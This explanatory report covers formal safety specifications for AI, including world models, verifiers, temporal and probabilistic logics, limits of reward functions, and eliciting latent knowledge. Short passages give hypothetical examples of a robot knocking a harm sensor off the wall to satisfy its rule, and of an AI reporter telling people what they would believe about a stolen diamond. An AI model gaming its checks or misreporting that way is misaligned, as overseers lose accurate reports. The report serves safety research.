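# Formal safety specifications for AI: stating safe behaviour in terms of a world model

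## What is a formal safety specification?

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. "The robot never strikes a person" is a safety rule in English. It becomes a formal specification once someone defines "person" and "strike" precisely enough for a proof. Engineers already write formal specifications for conventional machines, for instance that a drone stays inside a given region, that a robot's chance of collision stays under a bound, or that the software in a medical device does what it should. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of safety-critical AI should do the same, and they named a family of proposals for doing so Guaranteed Safe AI. They objected that testers can miss things. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around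 its safeguards within a day of its release.

The proposals share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. A safety specification defines which of those changes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that establishes, by proof or by a bound on probability, whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, the world model might cover braking distance, walking speeds and how often the sensors miss someone. The specification might require that the probability of hitting anyone in a year stay below one in a million. The verifier then derives from the model and the robot's controller whether the robot meets that requirement. The engineers need the world model to predict collisions, the specification to define how much risk is tolerable, and the verifier to give them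 grounds for believing that the robot stays within that limit.

If the verifier can show that the controller's outputs satisfy the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody understands how the controller produces them. Dalrymple and colleagues trace this division of labour to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

### Outputs and outcomes

Some safety rules can be enforced without a world model. For example, a simple filter can enforce "never print this string" by comparing each output with the forbidden text. A rule such as "never injure a person" does require a world model, because it concerns what happens after the system produces an output. A motor command that is harmless in an empty room can be dangerous in a crowded one, and "take two tablets" is good advice for only some patients, so checking the rule requires facts about the room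 or the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the first kind of rule as a specification over input-output relations and the second as a specification over input-outcome relations.

A manufacturer could, for example, build a DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a fixed list. This rule about outputs is comparatively easy to verify, but it does nothing about a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on the list. People want the machine not to help anyone make a pathogen. To specify that, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model of the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

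Designers are often tempted to specify a system's outputs instead of its effects on the world. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, observed this in military computing, where human behaviour is so hard to specify that designers describe only the machine's internal actions. They can then prove that a program will raise the voltage on a line, but what matters is whether it launches a missile only when the attack is real.

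### An older version of the idea

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is supposed to achieve, reached much the same structure decades earlier. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper which, in Zave's own summary, shows that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". They separate the requirement *R*, which people want to be true in the world, from the domain knowledge *K*, which is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. The specification *S* describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world. The engineers have done their job when the domain knowledge and the specification together imply the requirement:

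*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows by logical deduction from what stands on its left.

Zave and Jackson's "specification" covers only the machine's side, whereas a safety specification in Guaranteed Safe AI describes effects in the world, so it corresponds to their requirement *R*. The world model corresponds to *K* and the AI system's behaviour to *S*, and the verifier checks that *R* follows from *K* and *S*.

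A traffic light shows how the deduction can be valid while the requirement fails. Smith describes lights that change when a detector under the street registers metal. Suppose the requirement is that every vehicle waiting at a red light gets a green one. The specification is that the light turns green within a minute of the detector registering metal, and the domain knowledge is that every waiting vehicle contains enough metal to trip the detector. Together, these imply the requirement. But the domain knowledge is false, because bicycles, as Smith notes, often contain too little iron for these detectors. A cyclist can therefore be left waiting at the red light while the controller works exactly as specified.

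The word "vehicle" raises a further difficulty, because formal terms have to connect to real things somewhere. Zave and Jackson make this connection with what they call designations. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that reproduces their definitions, describes a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Every formal specification of the world therefore depends on some ordinary language. The people who write the designation decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, and no theorem prover can check their answer.

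### What a proof cannot cover

Smith had made the general argument in 1985, in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper opens with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on 5 October 1960 reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen, and the designers had not allowed for that. The officials who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

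Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have caught the error. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore establishes that two formal descriptions agree with each other, and Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and give up the word "correctness". The proof does not cover the relation between the model and the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the proof cannot reveal the omission. Simulation cannot reveal it either, because a simulation runs on the same model.

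Making the model complete cannot fix this either. Smith argues that a model is useful because it leaves things out, but a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers ignored.

He distinguished this from another failure, in which the formal statement does not capture what its author wanted. His example is a program that splits a number *C* into two factors, with the specification that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but its author wanted 2 and 7. The author adds that neither factor may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. The intent gap is the difference between what people want and what the formal statement says. It can occur even in arithmetic, where there is little doubt about the model, and it is wider for physical objects. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that specifies temperature, power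 consumption, cost and volume. A supplier could meet those terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that fires projectiles whenever someone opens the door.

When Smith wrote, proofs of correctness covered programs of a few hundred lines at most, but his argument does not depend on that limit, so better theorem provers do not refute it. He still thought that trying to construct a proof was valuable, because it forces people to write down their model and exposes many bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people see and dispute them.

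They also suggest accounting for the model's possible error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. This bound falls quickly as *n* grows, reaching about 37% after a thousand steps if the error rate is one in a thousand. Since ε has to come from observation, the question Smith raised becomes how good the evidence for ε is.

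### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in AI. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as two processes entering a critical section of code at once. Formally, *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it, there is a finite opening stretch σᵢ that no continuation β can repair:

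σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every β

A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. By contrast, a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a program terminates. No finite sequence of steps can violate it, since the good thing may still happen later.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This matters for building a verifier because the two kinds of property need different proofs. One proves safety by showing that each step preserves some condition, and liveness typically by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave a precise account of this link between the type of property and the type of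 proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" in the broader sense, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Their example of a household robot includes both kinds, since the robot should both do no harm to people and bring them things. If it is carrying insulin, failing to arrive may be as dangerous as a collision, yet no finite record of its movements can prove that it will never arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "the insulin arrives within ten minutes", makes the requirement a safety property in the strict sense, because a record of eleven minutes without insulin proves a violation. A limit on probability, such as one collision in a million hours, falls outside this classification because it applies to the whole distribution of runs, and no single run can violate it. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, can express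 the non-probabilistic examples, and its probabilistic extensions can express limits on probability.

### The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI

By the 2024 definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. There may be several models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Three conditions apply:

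- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of caution, by allowing for more than will in fact happen.

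The Thule station would have failed the last condition. To meet it, the designers would have had to include the moon, but the condition provides no procedure for finding out that they had left the moon out.

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. A policy π, which is the AI system's way of choosing actions, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set allows it to represent Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. For the hospital robot,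 ψ could be the lowest probability of a year without a collision that the model allows, and the permissible set could be all values above 0.999999.

The ceiling of 1 is deliberate. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it must be possible, at least in principle, to satisfy a safety specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. By contrast, much AI research describes good behaviour with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. The system learns to maximise the total, which may have no upper limit.

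### A scale of specifications

Specifications differ greatly in how much they cover and in who or what interprets them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. They don't give an example of each level, so the household robot examples below are this report's own.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
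| 0 | Nothing | The manufacturer sells the robot as training left it |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of human judges | A panel watches recordings and votes on whether the robot behaved safely |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model compares each planned action with the sentence "do not hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The arm never exceeds a set speed while any object is within a metre |
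| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | "The arm never presses on a person above a set force", where a trained network decides what is a person |
| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and humans audit | An AI system drafts several hundred formal rules for the home, and engineers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express | Experts write a formal definition of injury that covers burns, falls, poisoning and neglect |
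| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The robot's specification settles every conflict of wishes in any household |

The order of the levels is the authors' own judgement, which they introduce as "one way to do this" and don't support with measurements. It also doesn't account for the odds of success, so a correct speed limit at Level 3 could protect a family better than an incomplete definition of injury at Level 6. Someone who trusted several hundred audited rules more than one long hand-written definition could swap Levels 5 and 6 without contradicting any result in the paper.

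## How is a safety property written in mathematics?

Most formal languages for safety properties represent a possible future as a trajectory, a sequence of world states over time. They build formulas from predicates, statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "a person is in the path". The simplest languages can only rule out certain states. Richer ones can also specify the order of events, set a minimum distance, limit a probability or compare trajectories. This ranking from simple to rich is rough, because some languages can express distances but not probabilities, and others can express probabilities but not distances.

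Suppose the hospital robot crosses a busy corridor 100 times a day. At each crossing, a person is in its path with probability 0.1. If someone is there, the sensors miss them with probability 0.01, in which case the robot hits them. The probability of a collision at each crossing is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

### Forbidden states

The plainest way to write a safety property is to name a set *B* of bad states and require every trajectory to stay out of it:

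*s*ₜ ∉ *B* for every time *t*

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*. In the robot example, a state could list the positions of the robot and every person, and *B* would contain every state in which the robot touches a person. The formula then means "the robot never touches a person". To check it, a verifier works out which states the robot can reach and whether any of them are in *B*.

The crossing robot breaks this rule because a collision is possible, and would still break it if its sensors missed only one person in a billion. A set of states also doesn't record what happened earlier. The requirement "Once the robot has stopped for someone, it waits until they have gone" depends on that history, so the engineer would have to add a record of past stops to the state.

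### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules directly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines LTL formulas as built from basic propositions using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", along with four time operators (next, always, eventually and until). Engineers often write the last three as G (for "globally"), F (for "finally") and U. Each formula is either true or false of a whole infinite trajectory.

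"Whenever a person is in the path, the robot stands still until the path is clear" becomes:

G(person → (still U clear))

Whenever "person" is true, "clear" must be true then or later, and the robot must stand still until it is.

This translation requires the path to become clear at some point, because "until" includes that requirement. If a man faints in the robot's path and nobody comes, the robot violates the formula even though it correctly stands still forever. The intended formula was probably G(person → ((still U clear) ∨ G still)), which also permits waiting forever. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this correction removes an unwanted liveness property and leaves a pure safety property.

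### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and clocks. Its predicates compare a measured quantity *v* with a threshold ε, and its operators carry a time window [*a*, *b*]. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the grammar, in which a formula φ can take any of these forms:

φ ::= *v* ≥ ε | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | F[*a*,*b*] φ | G[*a*,*b*] φ | φ₁ U[*a*,*b*] φ₂

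The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". If *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person and a crossing takes ten seconds, "always stay at least 2 m away" becomes G[0,10](*d* ≥ 2).

STL also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, for how well it keeps the rule. The score follows the structure of the formula:

- The predicate *v* ≥ ε scores *v* − ε.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
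- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the robot records distances of 4.0, 2.6, 1.7 and 2.9 m during a crossing. Subtracting the 2 m minimum gives margins of 2.0, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.9 m. "Always" takes the lowest margin, so the crossing scores −0.3, meaning the robot came 30 cm too close.

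According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the size of the score as a cautious estimate of how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed. For instance, if the robot's closest approach was 2.6 m, every distance reading could be off by half a metre and the robot would still have kept the rule.

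The score can mislead when engineers use it to compare robots. It depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes within 1.7 m of a patient for an instant scores the same as one that follows a patient at 1.7 m for the whole crossing. Scoring a rule that combines distance with speed also means comparing metres with metres per second, and changing the unit of one can change which robot scores higher. It can't change the sign of a score, so it doesn't affect whether a robot is judged to satisfy the rule.

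A planner can also search for the route with the highest score. Smith and Leahy did this for teams of robots on a map of connected regions. One example rule requires a robot with a camera to spend three of every ten time units in a blue region, for 100 time units. The standard method turns the formula into a mixed-integer linear program, and the computation required grows exponentially with the length of time covered and the number of predicates. Smith and Leahy instead used a solver built for logical constraints. It was 50% to 96% faster than an open-source solver running the standard method, but Gurobi, a commercial solver, was faster still.

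### Probabilistic computation tree logic

None of these languages can state that a collision may happen, but only rarely. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for this, which *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) illustrates with rules such as a 90% chance of avoiding failure for ten steps. If each crossing counts as one step, "the chance of a collision in a day is at most 1%" becomes:

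P≤0.01 [F≤100 collision]

To evaluate this, the verifier adds up the probability of every trajectory with a collision in its first 100 steps. It can work step by step. Let *u*ₖ be the chance of at least one collision in *k* crossings. Then *u*₀ = 0, and if the crossings are independent:

*u*ₖ = 0.001 + 0.999 × *u*ₖ₋₁

After 100 crossings this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the robot fails. Better sensors with a miss rate of 0.001 would reduce the risk per crossing to 0.0001. The chance over a day would then be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.995%, and the robot would pass, but only narrowly, since a 101st crossing would raise the figure to 1.005%. If the rule had no time limit, even this robot would fail, because any fixed risk per crossing makes a collision almost certain in the long run.

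The formula also does not count how many collisions happen in a day. Sensors that work perfectly on 99 days in 100 and detect nothing on the remaining day still miss one person in a hundred on average. On a blind day the robot almost certainly hits someone, so the chance of a collision on a randomly chosen day is just under 1%, and the robot passes. Yet if nobody intervenes, it hits about ten people on each blind day, so it averages 0.1 collisions a day, the same as the robot that failed at 9.5%.

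PCTL can catch this with one probability statement inside another:

P≥1 [G(person → P≥0.99 [F≤2 still])]

This means that, in every state the robot can reach where a person is in the path, it has at least a 99% chance of standing still within two steps (here a step has to be a moment within a crossing). The robot whose sensors are blind on some days therefore fails if the world model includes that blindness in the state, because its chance of stopping on those days is zero. The original robot, which misses one person in a hundred every day, just meets this condition but fails the daily limit. A hospital that wants protection from both problems needs both formulas.

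### Counterfactual queries

A limit on collisions takes no account of what would have happened without the robot. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes counterfactual queries among the specifications its tools should handle. Her example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For the robot, one such rule could be:

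P(injury with the robot running ∧ no injury with the robot parked) ≤ 0.005

In words, there is at most a 0.5% chance that someone gets hurt on a day when nobody would have been hurt had the robot stayed parked.

This needs more information than two separate risk figures. Suppose the robot with the better sensors replaces trolleys pushed by porters. The robot injures someone on 0.995% of days, and the trolleys would injure someone on 2% of days if the robot were parked. The robot reduces the number of days with an injury, but the probability in the formula could still be anything from 0 to 0.995%. It is 0 if the robot only injures people on days when a trolley would have done so anyway, and 0.995% if it only injures people on days when a trolley would not have. To show whether the robot meets the limit, the world model has to describe how the same day would go with the robot running and with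 it parked. Whether this comparison captures harm is a separate question, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of harm.

### Hyperproperties

Some requirements concern the whole collection of trajectories that a system can produce. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to brake in the same way whatever people are wearing. Take two trajectories τ and τ′ to match if the same person walks the same way in different clothes. The requirement is then:

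for all τ and τ′: match(τ, τ′) → G(brake in τ ↔ brake in τ′)

No rule that judges trajectories one at a time can express the requirement that a robot treat people alike. Suppose one robot brakes 3 m from everyone and another brakes 1 m from everyone. Both treat people alike, so the rule would have to accept every trajectory that either can produce. A third robot brakes 3 m from staff in uniform and 1 m from everyone else. Each of its trajectories could have come from one of the first two robots, so the rule would have to accept the third robot too, even though it discriminates.

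Alpern and Schneider's properties are sets of trajectories. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can include the cautious robot's whole collection of trajectories and exclude the third robot's. Confidentiality requirements are often hyperproperties, such as the requirement that the robot's route not reveal which patient's medicine it is carrying. A verifier can check many hyperproperties by running two copies of the system side by side and applying an ordinary rule to the pair. This takes a lot of computation, since a model with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

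### What a reward function can express

Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards, mostly use none of these languages. They write a reward function *R* and train the system to maximise its expected total:

*J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)]

Here π is the policy, *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, E is the expected value, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Such a reward is called Markov because it depends only on the latest step. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety specifications can include probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactual queries and hyperproperties, which reward functions typically cannot express.

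Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But this requires knowing the right action in every state, and training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. They therefore ask whether a reward function ranks all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce.

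Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that even some simple tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". Suppose the robot alternates forever between junctions A and B, and at each it can keep left or right. People can get used to either side, as long as the robot is consistent. The acceptable policies are left at both junctions (LL) and right at both (RR), and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL. Since the robot's choice doesn't affect where it goes next, its total reward is what it earns at A plus what it earns at B. Write *a*_L for its discounted total from going left at A, and so on. Then:

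*V*(LL) + *V*(RR) = *a*_L + *b*_L + *a*_R + *b*_R = *V*(LR) + *V*(RL)

If both consistent policies scored higher than both inconsistent ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so no Markov reward can favour exactly the consistent policies.

LTL expresses the same rule in one short formula, G left ∨ G right, where ∨ means "or". A designer can also keep a single reward by adding the robot's previous choice to the state and rewarding the robot for repeating it, so whether a single reward can express the rule depends on what the state contains. A pair of rewards also works. Ignoring discounting, one reward gives +1 for going left at A and −1 for going left at B, and the other does the reverse. Only the consistent policies keep both totals at zero or above. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set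 of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards can pick out that set.

Some counterexamples don't matter in practice. In one from Abel and colleagues, the two policies differ only in a state that the system never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case of this kind, in which no reward can separate the policies because they behave identically. But the problem also arises in other cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, for a known, finite environment, constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

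Skalse and Abate identified three broad classes of task that Markov rewards mostly fail to express. The class most relevant to safety specifications combines several objectives, as in "make as many deliveries as possible, but keep the risk of collision under 1%". They proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum fixes how many extra deliveries make up for a given increase in collision risk. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000, one extra percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected score by 10 points, so 11 more deliveries outweigh it. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to set the penalty so high that the best policy stays under 1%, but the ranking of the other policies will still be wrong.

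Their second class is risk aversion. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate proved that for γ of at least 0.5, no new reward can capture this preference by making its totals rise more slowly as the old totals grow. This is because any reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order can only rescale the old totals or shift them by a constant. In a particular environment, many of those trajectories are impossible, so a suitable reward can sometimes exist.

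The third class concerns what the system could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". LTL can't express this either, because it describes only what actually happens. Computation tree logic, the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL, can express it as AG EF start, which means that from every state the robot might reach, some path leads back to the start. In any one known environment, a reward can also express the property, because the designer can list all the states with a way back and penalise the rest. But if someone locks a door, the list is wrong. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment.

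The limit of 1% on the crossing robot raises a difficulty of its own, which Subramani and colleagues analysed in their comparison of 17 ways to specify objectives. Suppose the hospital regards all robots under the limit as equally acceptable and all those over it as worse. Even a reward that judges whole days, and not just single steps, can't reproduce this ranking. Let *p* be the chance of a day with a collision, and let the reward give such a day the value *c* and every other day the value *n*. The expected reward is:

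*pc* + (1 − *p*)*n*

The robots at 0.2% and 0.9% score equally only if *c* equals *n*, but then the robot at 9.5% also gets the same score. The solution is to apply the threshold after taking the average, as Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does with its permissible set.

Under the standard axioms of expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks gambles by the average value of their outcomes, not by whether a probability meets a threshold. A defender of rewards could therefore reply that the problem is the hospital's ranking. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break these axioms are reasonable. The hospital's threshold seems defensible, because it decides which robots may operate, and the hospital can use other criteria to choose among those that pass.

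Temporal logic can't express every objective either. An LTL formula gives each trajectory only "true" or "false", so if three robots each always behave the same way in an environment without chance, it can't strictly rank them by number of deliveries. LTL, Markov rewards with memory and several other formalisms can each express objectives that the others cannot, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. Their results cover finite environments and policies that depend only on the current state, and not all of the results carry over to systems with memory.

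### Systems that mix discrete, continuous and random behaviour

The crossing robot runs on a digital controller, moves continuously and meets people at random. Engineers often simplify such systems by dividing time into steps, but this can hide a violation. If the robot had recorded only 4.0, 2.6 and 2.9 m and missed the moment at 1.7 m, its score would have been 0.6 instead of −0.3. *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025) argues that choosing a suitable step can be at least as hard as working with continuous time, especially when infinitely many events can occur in a finite time, as with an idealised bouncing ball. The paper defines a small programming language that combines continuous change, ordinary program steps and chance, and gives its programs a precise mathematical meaning.

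*A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (2026) presents rules for proving what will be true after such a program has run, including statements about probabilities and averages. One example is a proof that a faulty device, which repeatedly polls for events, has a probability of at most 0.002*T* of being in its error state after *T* seconds. This bound is 2% after ten seconds, but it reaches 100% after 500 seconds and then no longer limits the risk.

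*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) treats a temporal formula as a rule that assigns a real number to each trajectory, so the formula's value on a random trajectory is a random quantity. Most work on random systems instead treats the formula as an external test that a system passes or fails. With the paper's approach, engineers could study the whole distribution of the robot's distance scores across crossings, including how often the score falls below −0.3.

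ARIA wants a common foundation for all these kinds of system. Ammann describes a single mathematical framework for systems that mix discrete control, continuous physics, random environments and neural networks, in which specifications are written as probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists more than 20 teams working on the theory, including projects on specification languages and on proof certificates for temporal logic. The teams aim to produce a single dissertation-length document that defines the languages. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

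## What must the world model contain for a specification to have meaning?

A formula such as "the robot is never in contact with a person" has no meaning until someone defines "contact" in terms of the variables of a world model. If the model's state lists positions, "contact" can be defined as a distance of zero between robot and person. Suppose the robot also carries soup and must never scald anyone. A formula about positions alone can't express this requirement. If the positions are the same, soup at 40°C and soup at 90°C give the same state, so every predicate has the same value in both cases.

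In symbols, let Φ(*x*) be the model's state for a real situation *x*. Then for every predicate *p*:

Φ(*x*) = Φ(*x*′) ⇒ *p*(Φ(*x*)) = *p*(Φ(*x*′))

A richer logic doesn't help if the model's state leaves out a distinction the specification needs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. The model doesn't have to be complete, and a coarser one can make verification easier, though its predictions may be less accurate.

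### The Warsaw landing

A model can also contain variables that only roughly match the predicate. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The accident report, which Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, describes how the aircraft decided that it had landed. Ground spoilers, which are panels that destroy the wings' lift, and thrust reversers should open only on the ground. The designers defined "on the ground" separately for each:

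- For the spoilers, both main shock absorbers are compressed, or the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- For the reversers, both main shock absorbers are compressed.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual and banked to the right against a crosswind. The right main landing gear touched down 770 m along the runway. The nose gear followed three seconds later, but the left main gear came down only after nine seconds, at 1,525 m. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which depended separately on wheel speed, took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

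The rule "reversers open only on the ground" held throughout, but it was wrong to assume that an aircraft on the runway soon compresses both shock absorbers or spins both sets of wheels. The investigators blamed the crew's decisions, including continuing the landing despite an excessive tailwind, and said the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

The designers couldn't have fixed this simply by choosing a more cautious definition. A stricter test for "on the ground" makes the reversers less likely to open in the air but more likely to stay shut after a landing. The rule that uses the predicate determines which error is safer.

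### Facts and measurements

A good model has separate variables for "someone is hurt" (*H*) and "the sensor reports harm" (*R*). The rule G ¬*H* requires that nobody is ever hurt, while G ¬*R* requires only that the sensor never reports harm. A robot could satisfy G ¬*R* by knocking the sensor off the wall. If the model describes how *R* depends on *H*, and what can break that dependence, the verifier can check the rule about *H* even though nobody observes *H* directly. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be able to use such unobserved variables, and even counterfactual ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

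An engineer who writes the model by hand can name a variable *H*, but a learned model has no such labels. It may represent the harm somewhere among thousands of numbers, but nobody knows where. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network inside the system predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, although the network's internal state might well represent the theft. The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to answer "is the diamond still there?" from that internal state.

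People can supply correct training answers only in cases that they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the network's internal state gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so both fit the training data. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the second reporter wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described a conceivable case in which each one fails. This is worst-case reasoning, so it doesn't show that the methods would fail on any real network.

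Safety specifications are hard to apply when they refer to what a system believes. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against a chatbot giving advice it believes to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is hard for a black-box model.

### Neural predicates

When nobody can define a predicate by hand, engineers can train a network to decide it. This is Level 4 on the scale of specifications. For the rule "the arm never presses on a person with more than 50 newtons of force", it would work as follows:

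1. The engineers write the formula G(person → force ≤ 50), where "person" applies to whatever the arm is touching.
2. They tie "force" to an ordinary variable of the model and leave "person" undefined.
3. They collect examples of states, and people label each one as "person" or "not a person".
4. They train a network to score states and choose a threshold above which "person" counts as true.
5. The verifier checks the formula on the model's trajectories and runs the network wherever "person" appears.

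If the check succeeds, the arm never presses hard on anything that the network classifies as a person. Suppose the network fails to recognise a patient under a blanket. The verifier doesn't count pressing hard on that patient as a violation, because the error is in the specification. If the error were in the robot's sensors instead, the engineers could have included it in the world model, and the verifier would have counted the resulting injuries. The engineers can find the specification error only by testing the network on labelled examples, outside the proof.

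Engineers can sometimes avoid defining correct behaviour for a component by specifying the whole system instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car without defining correct object detection. The specification can require the car to keep a certain distance from every pedestrian in the world model, where each pedestrian's position is a variable. The verifier then checks the car's image classifier as part of the system, so a classification error that brings the car too close to a pedestrian violates the specification.

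### Learned unsafe regions

Roboticists have since used learned predicates inside learned world models. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill is hard to define in terms of positions but easy to recognise in a picture.

Their world model has an encoder, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state *z*, and a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. People labelled images as safe or failed, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier ℓ(*z*) that is negative for failures. The safety specification is therefore G(ℓ(*z*) ≥ 0).

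By the time the classifier detects a spill, it is too late to prevent it. The researchers therefore trained another network to approximate a value *V*, which covers the future as well:

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over actions *a* of E[*V*(*z*′)]}

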